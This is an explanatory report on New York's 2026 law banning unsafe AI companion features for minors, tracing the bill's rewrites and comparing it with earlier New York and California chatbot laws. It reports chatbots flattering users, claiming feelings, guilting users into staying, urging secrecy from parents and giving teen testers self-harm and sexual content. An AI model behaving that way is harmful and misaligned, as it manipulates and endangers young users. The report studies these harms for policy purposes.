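Companions can also make people feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), another group led by De Freitas found that talking to a companion eased adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect. The paper's longest experiment lasted a week, so its results don't contradict Fang's findings about heavy use over a month.

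The evidence that companions benefit teenagers is mostly self-reported. Robb and Mann found that 39% of companion users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practiced with a companion, most often starting a conversation. Girls reported this more often than boys (45% to 34%). Teenagers may overestimate how much the practice helped, but a shy 14-year-old could plausibly prefer to rehearse an apology with a machine first.

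The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* describes AI as a tool for some young people, a bridge to support for others and a substitute for care for a third group. Article 48 lets a chatbot answer a teenager who says she is lonely and suggest whom she might talk to, but not tell her that it cares about her. How much comfort the law removes depends on whether a teenager can feel heard by a chatbot that doesn't claim to care, and the loneliness experiments didn't test that.

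### How the evidence matches the twelve features

The evidence involving minors is most direct for two categories in the New York State Senate's enacted text: promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse (i), and sexually explicit content (l). Testers posing as teenagers obtained both sexual material and harmful replies on the subjects in the first category. Their tests showed that chatbots produce such content but did not measure its effect on children who read it. Legislators had little need for a trial measuring this effect, which no ethics board would approve.

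Kim's study gives some direct evidence about claims to be human or have feelings (a), claims of a relationship (b) and deception about being a machine (g). It shows that children like and trust a chatbot more when it talks like a friend. It doesn't show that this harms them, and the voice trial is a reason not to assume that it does.

The experiments on emotional appeals (c) and sycophancy (d) tested adults. Teenagers could be more susceptible. Robb and Mann found that 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusted companions' advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. The goodbye experiments also bear on the ban on outputs that put engagement ahead of safety (k), but they measured only engagement.

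None of these studies isolated the effect of unprompted questions about feelings (e), memory of personal matters (f) or encouragement to keep secrets and avoid help (j). RAND found that 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one. That shows how private these conversations are, but not that chatbots encouraged the secrecy, since teenagers keep many things from their parents anyway. A company could test the effect of memory fairly easily by switching it off for a random half of its adult users and comparing how attached the two groups became. The remaining category (h) covers any further features the attorney general bans by regulation, so researchers have nothing specific to test yet.

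## The laws New York and California already had by the end of 2025

Article 48 draws on two earlier New York laws, one on social media feeds and one on AI companions. It also resembles a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, on the same day he signed a milder one.

### The SAFE for Kids Act

Hochul signed the SAFE for Kids Act, now Article 45 of the General Business Law, in June 2024. The technology industry strongly opposed it and threatened to sue, according to Pluribus News' *Hochul signs landmark social media, youth data privacy bills* (2024).

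The act targets "addictive feeds", in which a platform uses what it knows about a user to choose and rank posts. A 15-year-old who lingers on one video about dieting may get twenty more without asking for any. The act requires a platform to get a parent's consent before giving a minor such a feed or sending notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. Without that consent, minors can still use the app and see posts from the accounts they follow.

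A rule that protects only minors is of little use if the platform doesn't know which users are minors. Most platforms ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. If the act punished only platforms that knew a user's age, they would have a good reason not to find out. The act therefore requires platforms to treat users as minors until they have checked their ages.

Article 48 copies this arrangement but leaves out parental consent, so a parent who wants a shy child to practice conversation with a simulated friend cannot authorize it.

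Legislators left the methods of checking age to the attorney general, and the act takes effect 180 days after her office issues the rules. In February 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1500* (2024) still listed the act as awaiting those rules, so it wasn't yet restricting any feeds at the end of 2025.

### Which chatbots Article 47 covers

Article 47 passed as part of the state budget in May 2025. *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025) traces it to two of her bills, so the same senator was behind both of New York's chatbot laws.

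It protects users of any age, but only when they are using an "AI companion". Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), that means a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, which can be a friendship as well as a romance. The system must do this in three ways:

- It retains information from earlier interactions, along with the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged.
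- It asks unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user.
- It keeps up an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The law covers only chatbots that have all three features, because the word "and" joins them. An operator could avoid Article 47 by making sure its chatbot never asked about feelings unprompted, even if the chatbot played a character with a name, a tragic past and a declared love for the user.

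The definition also excludes customer-service systems, tools for a business's internal use, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. Makers of general-purpose chatbots market them largely as help with work, so they could argue that the last exclusion exempts their products. Opponents could argue that a chatbot with memory and a warm manner is also designed for companionship, and a court would have to decide which purpose is primary.

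### Crisis referrals and reminders

The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars operators from providing an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. The protocol must include a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 line.

Article 47 requires "reasonable efforts" at detection but sets no standard of accuracy. An operator that scores messages for risk, as OpenAI did with Adam Raine's, has to choose the score that triggers a referral. If that score is too low, a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* gets a hotline number, but if it is too high, the software may miss a child who says only that everyone would be better off without her. The law doesn't require the operator to end the conversation, alert a parent or pass the case to a human.

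The second duty is to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. A teenager who has ten twenty-minute conversations with a companion in a day may therefore see one notice, while someone who talks from dinner until midnight will see two or three.

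These reminders would help users who think they are talking to a person, but they probably do less for the many who know Replika is software and have grown attached to it anyway.

### Penalties and enforcement

The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and to impose a penalty of up to $15,000 per day. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025), all the money goes to the state's suicide prevention fund. A year of maximum penalties for one continuing violation would total about $5.5 million, a small sum for OpenAI or Google. The law firm Fenwick points out in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that Article 47 doesn't explicitly let users sue.

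Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of the law when it took effect in November 2025. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) quotes her warning that young people who turn to AI for friendship may be at risk of "poor social development and dire outcomes". Attorney General Letitia James said she would hold companies accountable for unsafe products.

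James does not appear to have brought a case under Article 47 in the year since. In December 2025 she and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking for stronger safeguards, according to BABL AI (2025). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) does not list New York among the eight states that sued in October 2026.

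That same month, James cited the law's duties when she asked a court to protect users' data and children's safety in Character.AI's bankruptcy. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) mentions no penalty. In November she announced an AI enforcement unit that will help enforce the suicide-detection duty and other laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

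The lack of cases could mean that companies are complying, or that nobody has been checking closely. Outsiders can easily see whether an app displays a reminder, but not how often its detection software fails.

### SB 243, the bill California signed

California's SB 243 imposes similar duties and took effect on January 1, 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition is easier to apply to ChatGPT than New York's three-part test because it depends on what the chatbot can do rather than how its maker designed it.

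California requires operators to have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users in crisis to help, and to publish the protocol's details. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, which New York's Article 47 does not require.

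SB 243 adds duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. CalMatters (2025) describes the last duty as protection from "sexually explicit content", but the text covers only visual material and "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". A written sexual role-play, like the one Sewell Setzer's mother describes, might involve neither.

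California's SB 243 lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This is a substantial advantage over New York's law because families don't have to wait for an attorney general to act.

CalMatters reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, first opposed SB 243 but supported it after amendments. Common Sense Media withdrew its support because it concluded that legislators had conceded too much, and focused on AB 1064 instead. Its founder, James Steyer, later called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", quoted in Newsday (2025).

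### AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed

AB 1064 would have barred operators from making a companion chatbot available to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), set a penalty of $25,000 per violation and let harmed children and their parents sue. The final votes were 60 to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate.

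The definition of a companion in California's AB 1064 was based on the one in New York's Article 47, but with a narrower exclusion. Article 47 excludes systems designed and marketed "primarily" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, while AB 1064 excluded only those designed and marketed "solely" for such purposes. The narrower exclusion made it easier to argue that the bill covered ChatGPT, as the legislative analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) says it did.

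In his veto message, Newsom called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but said its restrictions might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and that the state could not prepare them by keeping AI from them. He promised to work on another bill the following year, and in September 2026 he signed a further law on chatbots and children, according to the Associated Press.

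CCIA had led a coalition asking for the veto. Its letter, CCIA (2025), objected to "vague and ambiguous definitions" and "unreasonable knowledge standards". In the legislative analysis, the coalition argued that ordinary weight-loss tips could encourage disordered eating in a child with an illness the chatbot had no information about. It also asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know if Santa is real, since one of the six behaviors was putting a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy.

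Supporters blamed the veto on lobbying. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Newsday, citing the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, reports at least $2.5 million in lobbying over six months, but that figure covers lobbying against a whole group of AI bills. Supporters also disputed the reasons for the veto, saying that the bill still allowed chatbots to be used for teaching and that late amendments had narrowed it to a short list of the worst behaviors.

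This doesn't fully answer Newsom's objection. The amendments shortened the list, but an operator still had to show that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of anything on it. No developer can rule out an occasional flattering or harmful reply, so a cautious company might well have seen excluding everyone under 18 as the only safe option. It is unclear whether courts would have read "foreseeably" so strictly.

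### What New York reused

Much of AB 1064 reappears in the New York State Senate's text of Article 48. Common Sense Media sponsored the California bill and backed the New York one, which probably explains the resemblance.

| AB 1064 | Article 48 |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating | Category (i), without violence |
| Offering unsupervised therapy, or discouraging a child from seeking help | Category (j) on seeking help; (b) on claiming a professional relationship |
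| Encouraging harm to others or illegal activity | No general equivalent |
| Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Category (l) |
| Putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Category (d), flattery or sycophancy |
| Optimizing engagement in a way that supersedes safety guardrails | Category (k), in similar words |
| $25,000 per violation | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Lawsuits by children and parents | None |
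| From 2027, operators must reasonably determine that a user is not a child | Operators must use an approved age check before providing the features |

AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering children any chatbot capable of the listed behavior. The biggest change in Article 48 is that it prohibits only the features, so children can still use the chatbot. This partly answers Newsom's objection, although a feature such as sycophancy is hard to remove completely.

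New York also went further than California in one respect. AB 1064 used unprompted emotional questions and memory of the user only to define a companion, while Article 48 requires operators to withhold both from minors, in categories (e) and (f). Category (e), which covers the emotional questions, takes its wording almost directly from the definition of a companion in Article 47.

### What reminders and referrals left untouched

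Suppose a 14-year-old in Rochester opens a companion app in December 2026 and sees a notice that she is not talking to a human. The companion then says that it has been lonely without her, that her friends don't understand her as it does, and that her mother needn't know about their talks. Unless she mentions suicide or self-harm, Article 47 requires nothing more for three hours. If she does mention it, the app must refer her to a crisis service, but the companion can then resume sending the same kinds of messages.

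California's SB 243 also requires a reminder to take a break if the operator knows the user is a minor. Neither California's law nor New York's requires operators to find out a user's age, and neither restricts flattery, claims of love or attempts to make users feel guilty for leaving.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors was voluntary, and in the bankruptcy case the attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse it. Article 47 would not prevent a reversal. Under Article 48, a buyer could still reopen the chats to New York teenagers, but only after removing the listed features.

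## January to June 2026: how the bill was rewritten and passed

In January 2026, Hochul proposed requiring online platforms to disable some AI chatbot features for children. A New York governor can include policy as well as spending in the state budget, and Article 47 had passed that way in 2025. Gonzalez's bill took the slower route of separate legislation.

It is unclear whether the budget included any of Hochul's proposal. Lawmakers agreed on the budget only after several delays, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. When Gonzalez's bill passed in June, Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said the governor had first proposed "first in the nation guardrails" on chatbots in 2025, Bloomberg Government reports. She presumably meant Article 47. A new rule for children in that spring's budget would have been a more recent achievement,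 so its absence from her reported remarks is weak evidence that the budget didn't include one.

### From introduction to the Senate floor

Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, developed S9051 with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. James's office therefore helped write a law that it would enforce, which may explain why every version let the attorney general add to the list of banned features.

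Some early supporters of the bill saw benefits in chatbots. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference, a civil rights group, said they could be "powerful learning supports" for students when no teacher or parent was available. A bill that restricted features without banning chatbots was consistent with that view.

The bill restricted the use of information about a user's well-being, but not its storage. Gonzalez's announcement incorrectly described a ban on "storing and use" of that information, and Bloomberg Government incorrectly reported in June that platforms could not "retain" minors' data. Hochul made the same mistake at the signing.

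The committee approved S9051 and ten other bills on February 25, at its first meeting of the session, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). CCIA (2026), the technology trade group that had fought California's AB 1064, opposed the bill in a letter to the committee the same day. The bill then went to the Finance Committee, which sent it to the full Senate on April 28.

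FastDemocracy records two committee votes, 7 to 0 and 20 to 0. It doesn't name the committees, but they were evidently Internet and Technology, then Finance. The 20 senators who voted yes in the second included Republicans such as George Borrello and Thomas O'Mara, so the bill had support from both parties before its sponsors removed the provisions that business groups disliked most.

Bores introduced A10379 in the Assembly on March 3. The March 23 version, the New York State Assembly's *A. 10379-A* (2026), had the same provisions as the Senate bill.

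### The right to sue

The bill's first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), included a private right of action, which would have let anyone injured by a violation sue the chatbot's operator, its developer, or an individual who controlled either company's compliance, such as a chief executive. A court could have awarded compensation, punitive damages, attorneys' fees and the profits from the violation.

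The print also contained a rebuttable presumption. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he then did so, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the other side disproved it.

This would have helped a New York family in the Raines' position with causation, the hardest part of their case. The company would have had to show that its chatbot made no difference, which is difficult when the person who could best explain his reasons is dead. The family would still have had to prove that the chatbot encouraged self-harm.

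The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, attacked these provisions in a memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). The council predicted that the provisions would attract lawyers looking for settlements and expose small education companies and nonprofits to unpredictable costs. It wanted only the attorney general to be able to enforce the law.

The concern about small organizations was reasonable, since a nonprofit with a reading tutor can't fund a long trial as easily as Google can. But the Business Council exaggerated the provisions' scope in its memo. It wrote that people could sue without a concrete injury, although that version of the bill allowed only an individual "who suffers injury as a result of a violation" to sue. It also said the presumption applied to any case of self-harm by a minor, when it applied only if the chatbot had encouraged the harm.

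On May 11, Gonzalez and Bores removed the private right of action, the punitive damages and the presumption. Families can still bring ordinary claims like the Raines', but Article 48 does not make causation easier to prove.

### The ban on "I"

The January print also listed a chatbot's use of personal pronouns to describe itself, "including but not limited to 'I', 'my' and 'me'", as an unsafe feature. A maths tutoring chatbot could have written "The second line has a sign error" but not "I see a sign error in the second line".

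The rule had a plausible purpose, since "I" suggests that someone is speaking. It was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can search a transcript for three short words, whereas people will argue about what counts as flattery. But language models learn from text in which people constantly call themselves "I", so a developer would have had to train the model not to use the words or filter them out of every reply, and a single slip could have been a violation.

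The Business Council argued that the ban would "fundamentally break" natural conversation, and gave the example of a shopping assistant that says "I found three options for you". This was a poor example, because that version of the bill exempted chatbots used solely for customer service or product information. The objection was much stronger for general-purpose chatbots, which had no exemption and use "I" in most conversations.

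The sponsors also dropped this rule on May 11, so a chatbot can now tell a teenager "I found an error". They kept related bans on suggesting that the chatbot is human or has feelings, for example by saying "I missed you". Those bans more directly address the harm the sponsors were worried about.

### What changed between the prints

The rewritten bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-A* (2026), appeared on a Monday, two days after the date on the Business Council's memo. That was probably too little time for the memo itself to have prompted such an extensive rewrite, though business groups may have raised the same points earlier. The floor transcript in New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026) records the amendment as one item in a list of bills. Bores's matching version was New York State Assembly's *A. 10379-B* (2026).

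The sponsors amended the bill again on June 1. That print, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), became law.

| Provision | January 27 (S9051) | May 11 (S9051-A) | June 1 (S9051-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the product | "Advanced chatbot" | "Advanced chatbot" | "Covered AI companion" |
| List of features | Five headings, with most companion features under the first | Twelve separate categories | Twelve separate categories |
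| First-person pronouns | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Ban only when placed above the user's safety | Ban in all cases | Ban in all cases |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | No separate ban | Ban | Ban |
| Promoting substantial physical harm to others | Ban | Ban | Not on the list |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Yes, with punitive damages and a presumption of causation | No | No |
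| Developers | Open to private lawsuits | Still in the definitions, but with no duties of their own | Not mentioned |
| Customer-service exemption | Yes | Only if the chatbot gives direct responses and can't discuss other topics | Only if the chatbot can't discuss other topics |
| Exemption for efficiency, research or technical assistance | No | No | Only if the chatbot can't discuss other topics |
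| Internal-use exemption | Businesses and government agencies | Businesses and government agencies | Businesses |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The penalty is $25,000 in every print of the bill. Common Sense Media, which helped to develop the bill, wrongly gave it as $5,000 in a fact sheet of May 19, eight days after the May print. That number may have come from Article 45, the social media law, which has a maximum of $5,000 per violation.

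### How the May print widened the ban

The sponsors gave up private lawsuits but made the list of banned features stricter. The January print restricted outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". That rule would have covered a chatbot that praised a girl with an eating disorder for skipping dinner, but probably not one that told a boy his dull poem was brilliant. The May print removed the comparison with safety, so the rule now covers both.

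This made the rule simpler to apply in one way, because the attorney general no longer has to show that anyone's safety was at stake, but harder to obey, because developers can't fully train flattery away. The Business Council's memo did not discuss flattery, but it had complained that an AI tutor might break the law by saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". The May print allowed the tutor to say "I", but the compliment might now count as flattery.

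The new layout of the list also weakened a possible defense. In January, flattery, memory and unprompted emotional questions all came under a heading about simulating "companionship or an interpersonal relationship". The maker of a homework tool that remembered a student's dyslexia could have argued that this memory had nothing to do with companionship. The May print made each feature a separate category, so that argument largely no longer applied.

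The sponsors also added a ban on deceiving minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The Business Council had asked for companies to be liable only where deception had occurred, which would have protected them from liability if their chatbots clearly disclosed that they were AI. The sponsors instead made deception one more way to break the law. They also allowed the attorney general to ban further deceptive features by regulation, although the council had objected to her having any such power.

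The January version of one rule covered any suggestion that the chatbot was "a real or fictional individual or character", which would have included a cartoon calculator with a name. Since May, the rule has covered only characters that are human, alive or capable of human emotions, so the calculator is allowed if it has no feelings.

### The June print

The Business Council wanted the bill to use Article 47's narrower definition of an AI companion. On June 1 the sponsors replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion", but they kept the old definition almost word for word. That definition still covers general-purpose chatbots, and it "includes but is not limited to" companions under Article 47. The new name makes the law easy to misread, because people naturally assume a law on AI companions leaves out ChatGPT.

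The council had more success with its argument that a company supplying a model to others shouldn't be liable for products it doesn't control. When legislators removed private lawsuits from the bill in May, they also removed the only provision that named developers as possible defendants. The June print then deleted developers from the definitions and stopped covering anyone who "indirectly" makes a chatbot available. A developer that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does, is still an operator. MultiState describes a similar shift across the session's AI bills, from regulating developers to regulating how people use AI.

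The added exemption, for efficiency improvements and research or technical assistance, uses a phrase from Article 47 but is much harder to qualify for. Article 47 excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for such work. The June print requires that the chatbot be unable to discuss other topics, which rules out general-purpose chatbots however they are marketed. The council had also asked for an exemption for educational tools and a chance for operators to fix violations before facing penalties, but got neither.

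The rewrite removed the reference to state and local agencies from the internal-use exemption. This may have been an accident, since the new wording resembles Article 47's exclusion for businesses and is missing a word: it refers to a system "used by a business entity, internal purposes or employee productivity".

The sponsors also added temporary age-check standards to the bill, for use until the attorney general's rules take effect, and replaced the 180-day rule for the start date with a fixed date of January 1, 2027. Hochul signed the bill on October 28, which left operators 65 days to comply. Under the old rule, they would have had until April 26, 2027. In early June, the fixed date probably seemed to give operators more time, because a bill signed that week would have taken effect in early December under the old rule.

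### The votes on June 4 and 5

On June 4, the Senate's last scheduled day, CCIA (2026) wrote to a lawyer for the Republican minority asking that the bill be "laid aside". A senator can say "lay it aside" when a bill comes up, which takes it off the list of uncontroversial bills and allows a debate. Senator Andrew Lanza, a Republican, did this to other bills that afternoon.

According to the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026), S9051-B passed 60 to 0, and no senator spoke about it before the clerk moved on to the next bill. By then it listed 14 sponsors, including the Republicans Jack Martins, Anthony Palumbo and William Weber.

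The Assembly's version, A10379-C, had the same text, and the New York State Assembly's *A10379 Summary* lists 36 cosponsors. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously the next day. TechTimes' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* gives the vote as 137 to 0, citing the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. That count is plausible for a chamber of 150 members but less certain than the Senate's because it doesn't come from an official record.

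Bores, who was then running for Congress, told Bloomberg Government that the bill had faced significant opposition from technology and business groups, but no member of either house voted against it. The choice was easy for members in an election year because the bill was about children's safety, had the attorney general's public support and allowed no new private lawsuits. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had worked for more than a year to pass the bill.

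The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, praised lawmakers who "refused to let Big Tech write the rules". The praise is fair for the list of features, which became stricter during the spring, but less convincing on enforcement, where the sponsors had accepted the Business Council's main demand.

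## The text passed in June 2026: the twelve banned features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which both houses passed with no votes against, defines "unsafe AI companion features" in section 1800(8). The definition has twelve lettered categories, and some are much clearer than others. A chatbot that encourages a child to stop eating is easy to recognize, but it is harder to decide whether "That's a smart question" is flattery, and the bill gives no guidance on this.

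For a user under 18, the easy cases look roughly like this:

| Category | Wording in brief | Plainly banned | Plainly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is a character that is human, alive or has human emotions | "I missed you today" | "I'm a computer program" |
| (b) | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or an authority role | "As your therapist, I'd wait" | "A school counselor could help with this" |
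| (c) | Personal opinions or emotional appeals, even on request | "Don't go yet, you'll break my heart" | "Most critics rank *Hamlet* above *Titus Andronicus*" |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | "You're a genius and your teacher is jealous" | "Your answer to question 3 is correct" |
| (e) | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "The capital of Peru is Lima. Are you lonely tonight?" | Asking what happened after a user writes that she is upset |
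| (f) | Using health or personal information from more than twelve hours ago or an earlier session | "Is your mother home from the hospital yet?" | Keeping the British spelling a user chose last week |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature | "There's a real person typing this" | A notice that the chatbot is software |
| (h) | Other companion-like or deceptive features that the attorney general bans by regulation | Nothing until there is a regulation | Any feature outside the regulations and the other categories |
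| (i) | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | Tips for hiding skipped meals from parents | The number of a crisis line |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy about the chatbot, self-isolation or not seeking help | "Let's keep these talks between us" | "Could you tell your aunt?" |
| (k) | Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Resuming a role-play that a safety rule had stopped, to keep the user from leaving | "Do you want another practice question?" |
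| (l) | Being, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | A sexual role-play in writing | An explanation of puberty |

### Design features and stray answers

All twelve categories share the same opening words, which define an unsafe feature as one or more "design features that, at any point during" an interaction between chatbot and user, do one of the listed things. The text doesn't define "design feature", so it is unclear whether the law covers a chatbot that does one of these things by accident.

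A language model normally generates each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a thousand sensible answers and then one that tells a child the model was worried about her. Nobody at the company wrote or wanted that reply, so it is unclear whether the company has "provided" a feature.

On a strict reading, one reply is enough to violate the law. The phrase "at any point" supports this reading, and the text doesn't require the operator to have intended the reply or let it happen repeatedly. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a single unexpected output creates liability, and he warns companies not to assume they comply because their chatbot generally behaves well. California's 2026 chatbot law, SB 1119, generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, so a company there can point to its testing. The law firm Fox Rothschild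 similarly contrasts Article 48, which prohibits features outright, with earlier companion laws, which rely on safety mechanisms and reasonable measures.

A looser reading gives more weight to the word "design". If every bad reply counted, the legislature could have just banned the replies, and courts try to avoid readings that make some of a statute's words useless. On this reading, "at any point" still prevents an operator from defending a chatbot by showing that its first fifty replies were fine. That matters because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

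The looser reading is probably better, partly because no large operator could comply with the strict one. If a chatbot sends New York teenagers a million replies a day and flatters the user in only one out of 10,000, it still sends 100 flattering replies a day. But even under the looser reading, a chatbot that flatters users in one reply out of twenty has a tendency that its training produced, and a court could reasonably call that a feature of its design whether or not anyone wanted it. The text doesn't specify where between those two rates a mistake becomes a feature.

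### Seeming human or close to the user

Categories (a), (b), (g) and (h) cover features that give the impression that someone is there. Common Sense Media argued in its fact sheet that chatbots simulate intimacy through emotional mirroring and constant validation and availability. It warned that this speeds up attachment and can displace a child's real relationships.

Category (a) also covers nonhuman characters. A chatbot can't claim to be a talking dragon, because a dragon is alive, or a robot that gets sad, because sadness is an emotion. It is unclear whether the category covers polite phrases like "I'm happy to help" and "I'm sorry to hear that." They claim emotions if taken literally, though few teenagers would take them that way.

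A harder case is a history student who asks a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln so that she can interview him. A reply that begins "When I was a boy in Kentucky" presents the chatbot as Lincoln, and therefore as human. The operator could argue that the reply doesn't "suggest" to the student that the chatbot is human, because she asked for the role-play. That argument is sensible, but it would also excuse a chatbot that plays a girlfriend for a boy who asks for one, which would leave the ban with very little effect. The chatbot could avoid the problem by writing the interview as a script in which Lincoln is plainly a character.

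Under category (b), a chatbot can't claim to be the user's friend, partner, therapist or teacher. People confide in those who fill these roles and tend to follow their advice, which is why Megan Garcia objected to a chatbot posing as a licensed psychotherapist. AI tutors are harder to classify. "I'm your algebra tutor" seems to state a professional relationship, while "This program explains algebra" doesn't, even if the lesson is identical. The word "implying" might also cover an app that never calls itself a tutor but acts like one all year. The January print gave examples of forbidden roles, including coach and counselor, but the enacted text gives none.

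Category (g) bans features that are "deceptive as to minors" about the chatbot's nature. Section 1800(11) defines that phrase as outputs that have "the capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", or that create "an atmosphere conducive to fraud". The attorney general can meet this test by showing that the output could easily mislead a gullible child, without finding a child who believed the chatbot was a person or proving that the company meant to fool anyone. New York courts have long used similar language in the attorney general's fraud cases, to protect buyers who don't stop to think.

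A notice that the chatbot is AI may therefore not be enough. A 16-year-old will understand it, but a credulous seven-year-old may still believe that an on-screen fox that breathes and blinks is real. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the ban covers a voice with natural hesitations. It is also unclear whether the ban covers typing dots that imitate a person composing a message, because the definition covers the chatbot's "outputs" and the dots come from the app around the model.

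The word "non-sentient" implies that AI has no sentience, which some developers consider an open question. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to express uncertainty about whether it has experiences. If a 14-year-old asks Claude whether it is conscious and Claude replies that nobody knows, the reply may be honest and still count as deceptive under the law.

Category (h) allows the attorney general to add other design features by regulation if they simulate companionship or a relationship, or are deceptive as to minors, but it bans nothing yet. A "friendship level" that rises each day a child chats would be an obvious candidate. A plain count of consecutive days is more doubtful, since it rewards a habit without simulating a relationship, and a dark background would not qualify.

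Fox Rothschild's summary lists simulated companionship as if the law already banned it in general. That reading would make several other categories almost unnecessary. The words "as identified via regulations" more naturally apply to all of (h). They clearly did in the January print, which didn't yet mention deception.

The attorney general's power has limits, because a new feature has to meet one of those two conditions, though the Business Council complained in its memo that the power had "no legislative guardrails". The phrase "simulates companionship" could still cover a great deal.

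### Opinions, flattery and questions about feelings

According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo discusses chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to prolong the conversation. The ban on emotional appeals in category (c) responds directly to this behavior and would cover most of the guilt-laden goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

The other half of (c), on personal opinions, is harder to justify. It applies to "prompted or unprompted" outputs, so it covers opinions even when the student asked for them. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) questions whether a chatbot must avoid ordinary opinion-like phrasing when a user asks "What do you think?"

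The important word in the rule is "framed". "I think the second paragraph is weak" frames a judgment as the chatbot's own. "The second paragraph is weak" makes the same judgment without that frame, and is probably lawful. But "I think" reminds readers that they are getting a judgment and may disagree with it. Without it, a statement like "Your mother is being unreasonable" sounds more certain and could easily do more harm. The sponsors were presumably worried that teenagers would give special weight to the views of something that felt like a friend, and removing "I think" does make a chatbot feel slightly less like one.

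Category (d), flattery or sycophancy, has some of the best support on the list from Cheng and colleagues' experiments with adults, but the text defines neither word. In ordinary use, flattery means excessive or insincere praise. Sincerity is hard to judge in a chatbot, so a court would probably have to consider whether the praise fits the work. For example, "Your proof is correct and shorter than the one in the textbook" isn't flattery if it's true.

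Popular AI's example, "That's a smart question", is more doubtful. A chatbot can say this about almost any question, and then the praise has little to do with what the student asked. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, which Brinsa quotes, a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement or flattery, but the distinction may not matter, since pride is a human emotion and (a) forbids the chatbot from claiming one. The chatbot could instead say "Telling someone was a good idea", which would keep most of the encouragement without claiming an emotion.

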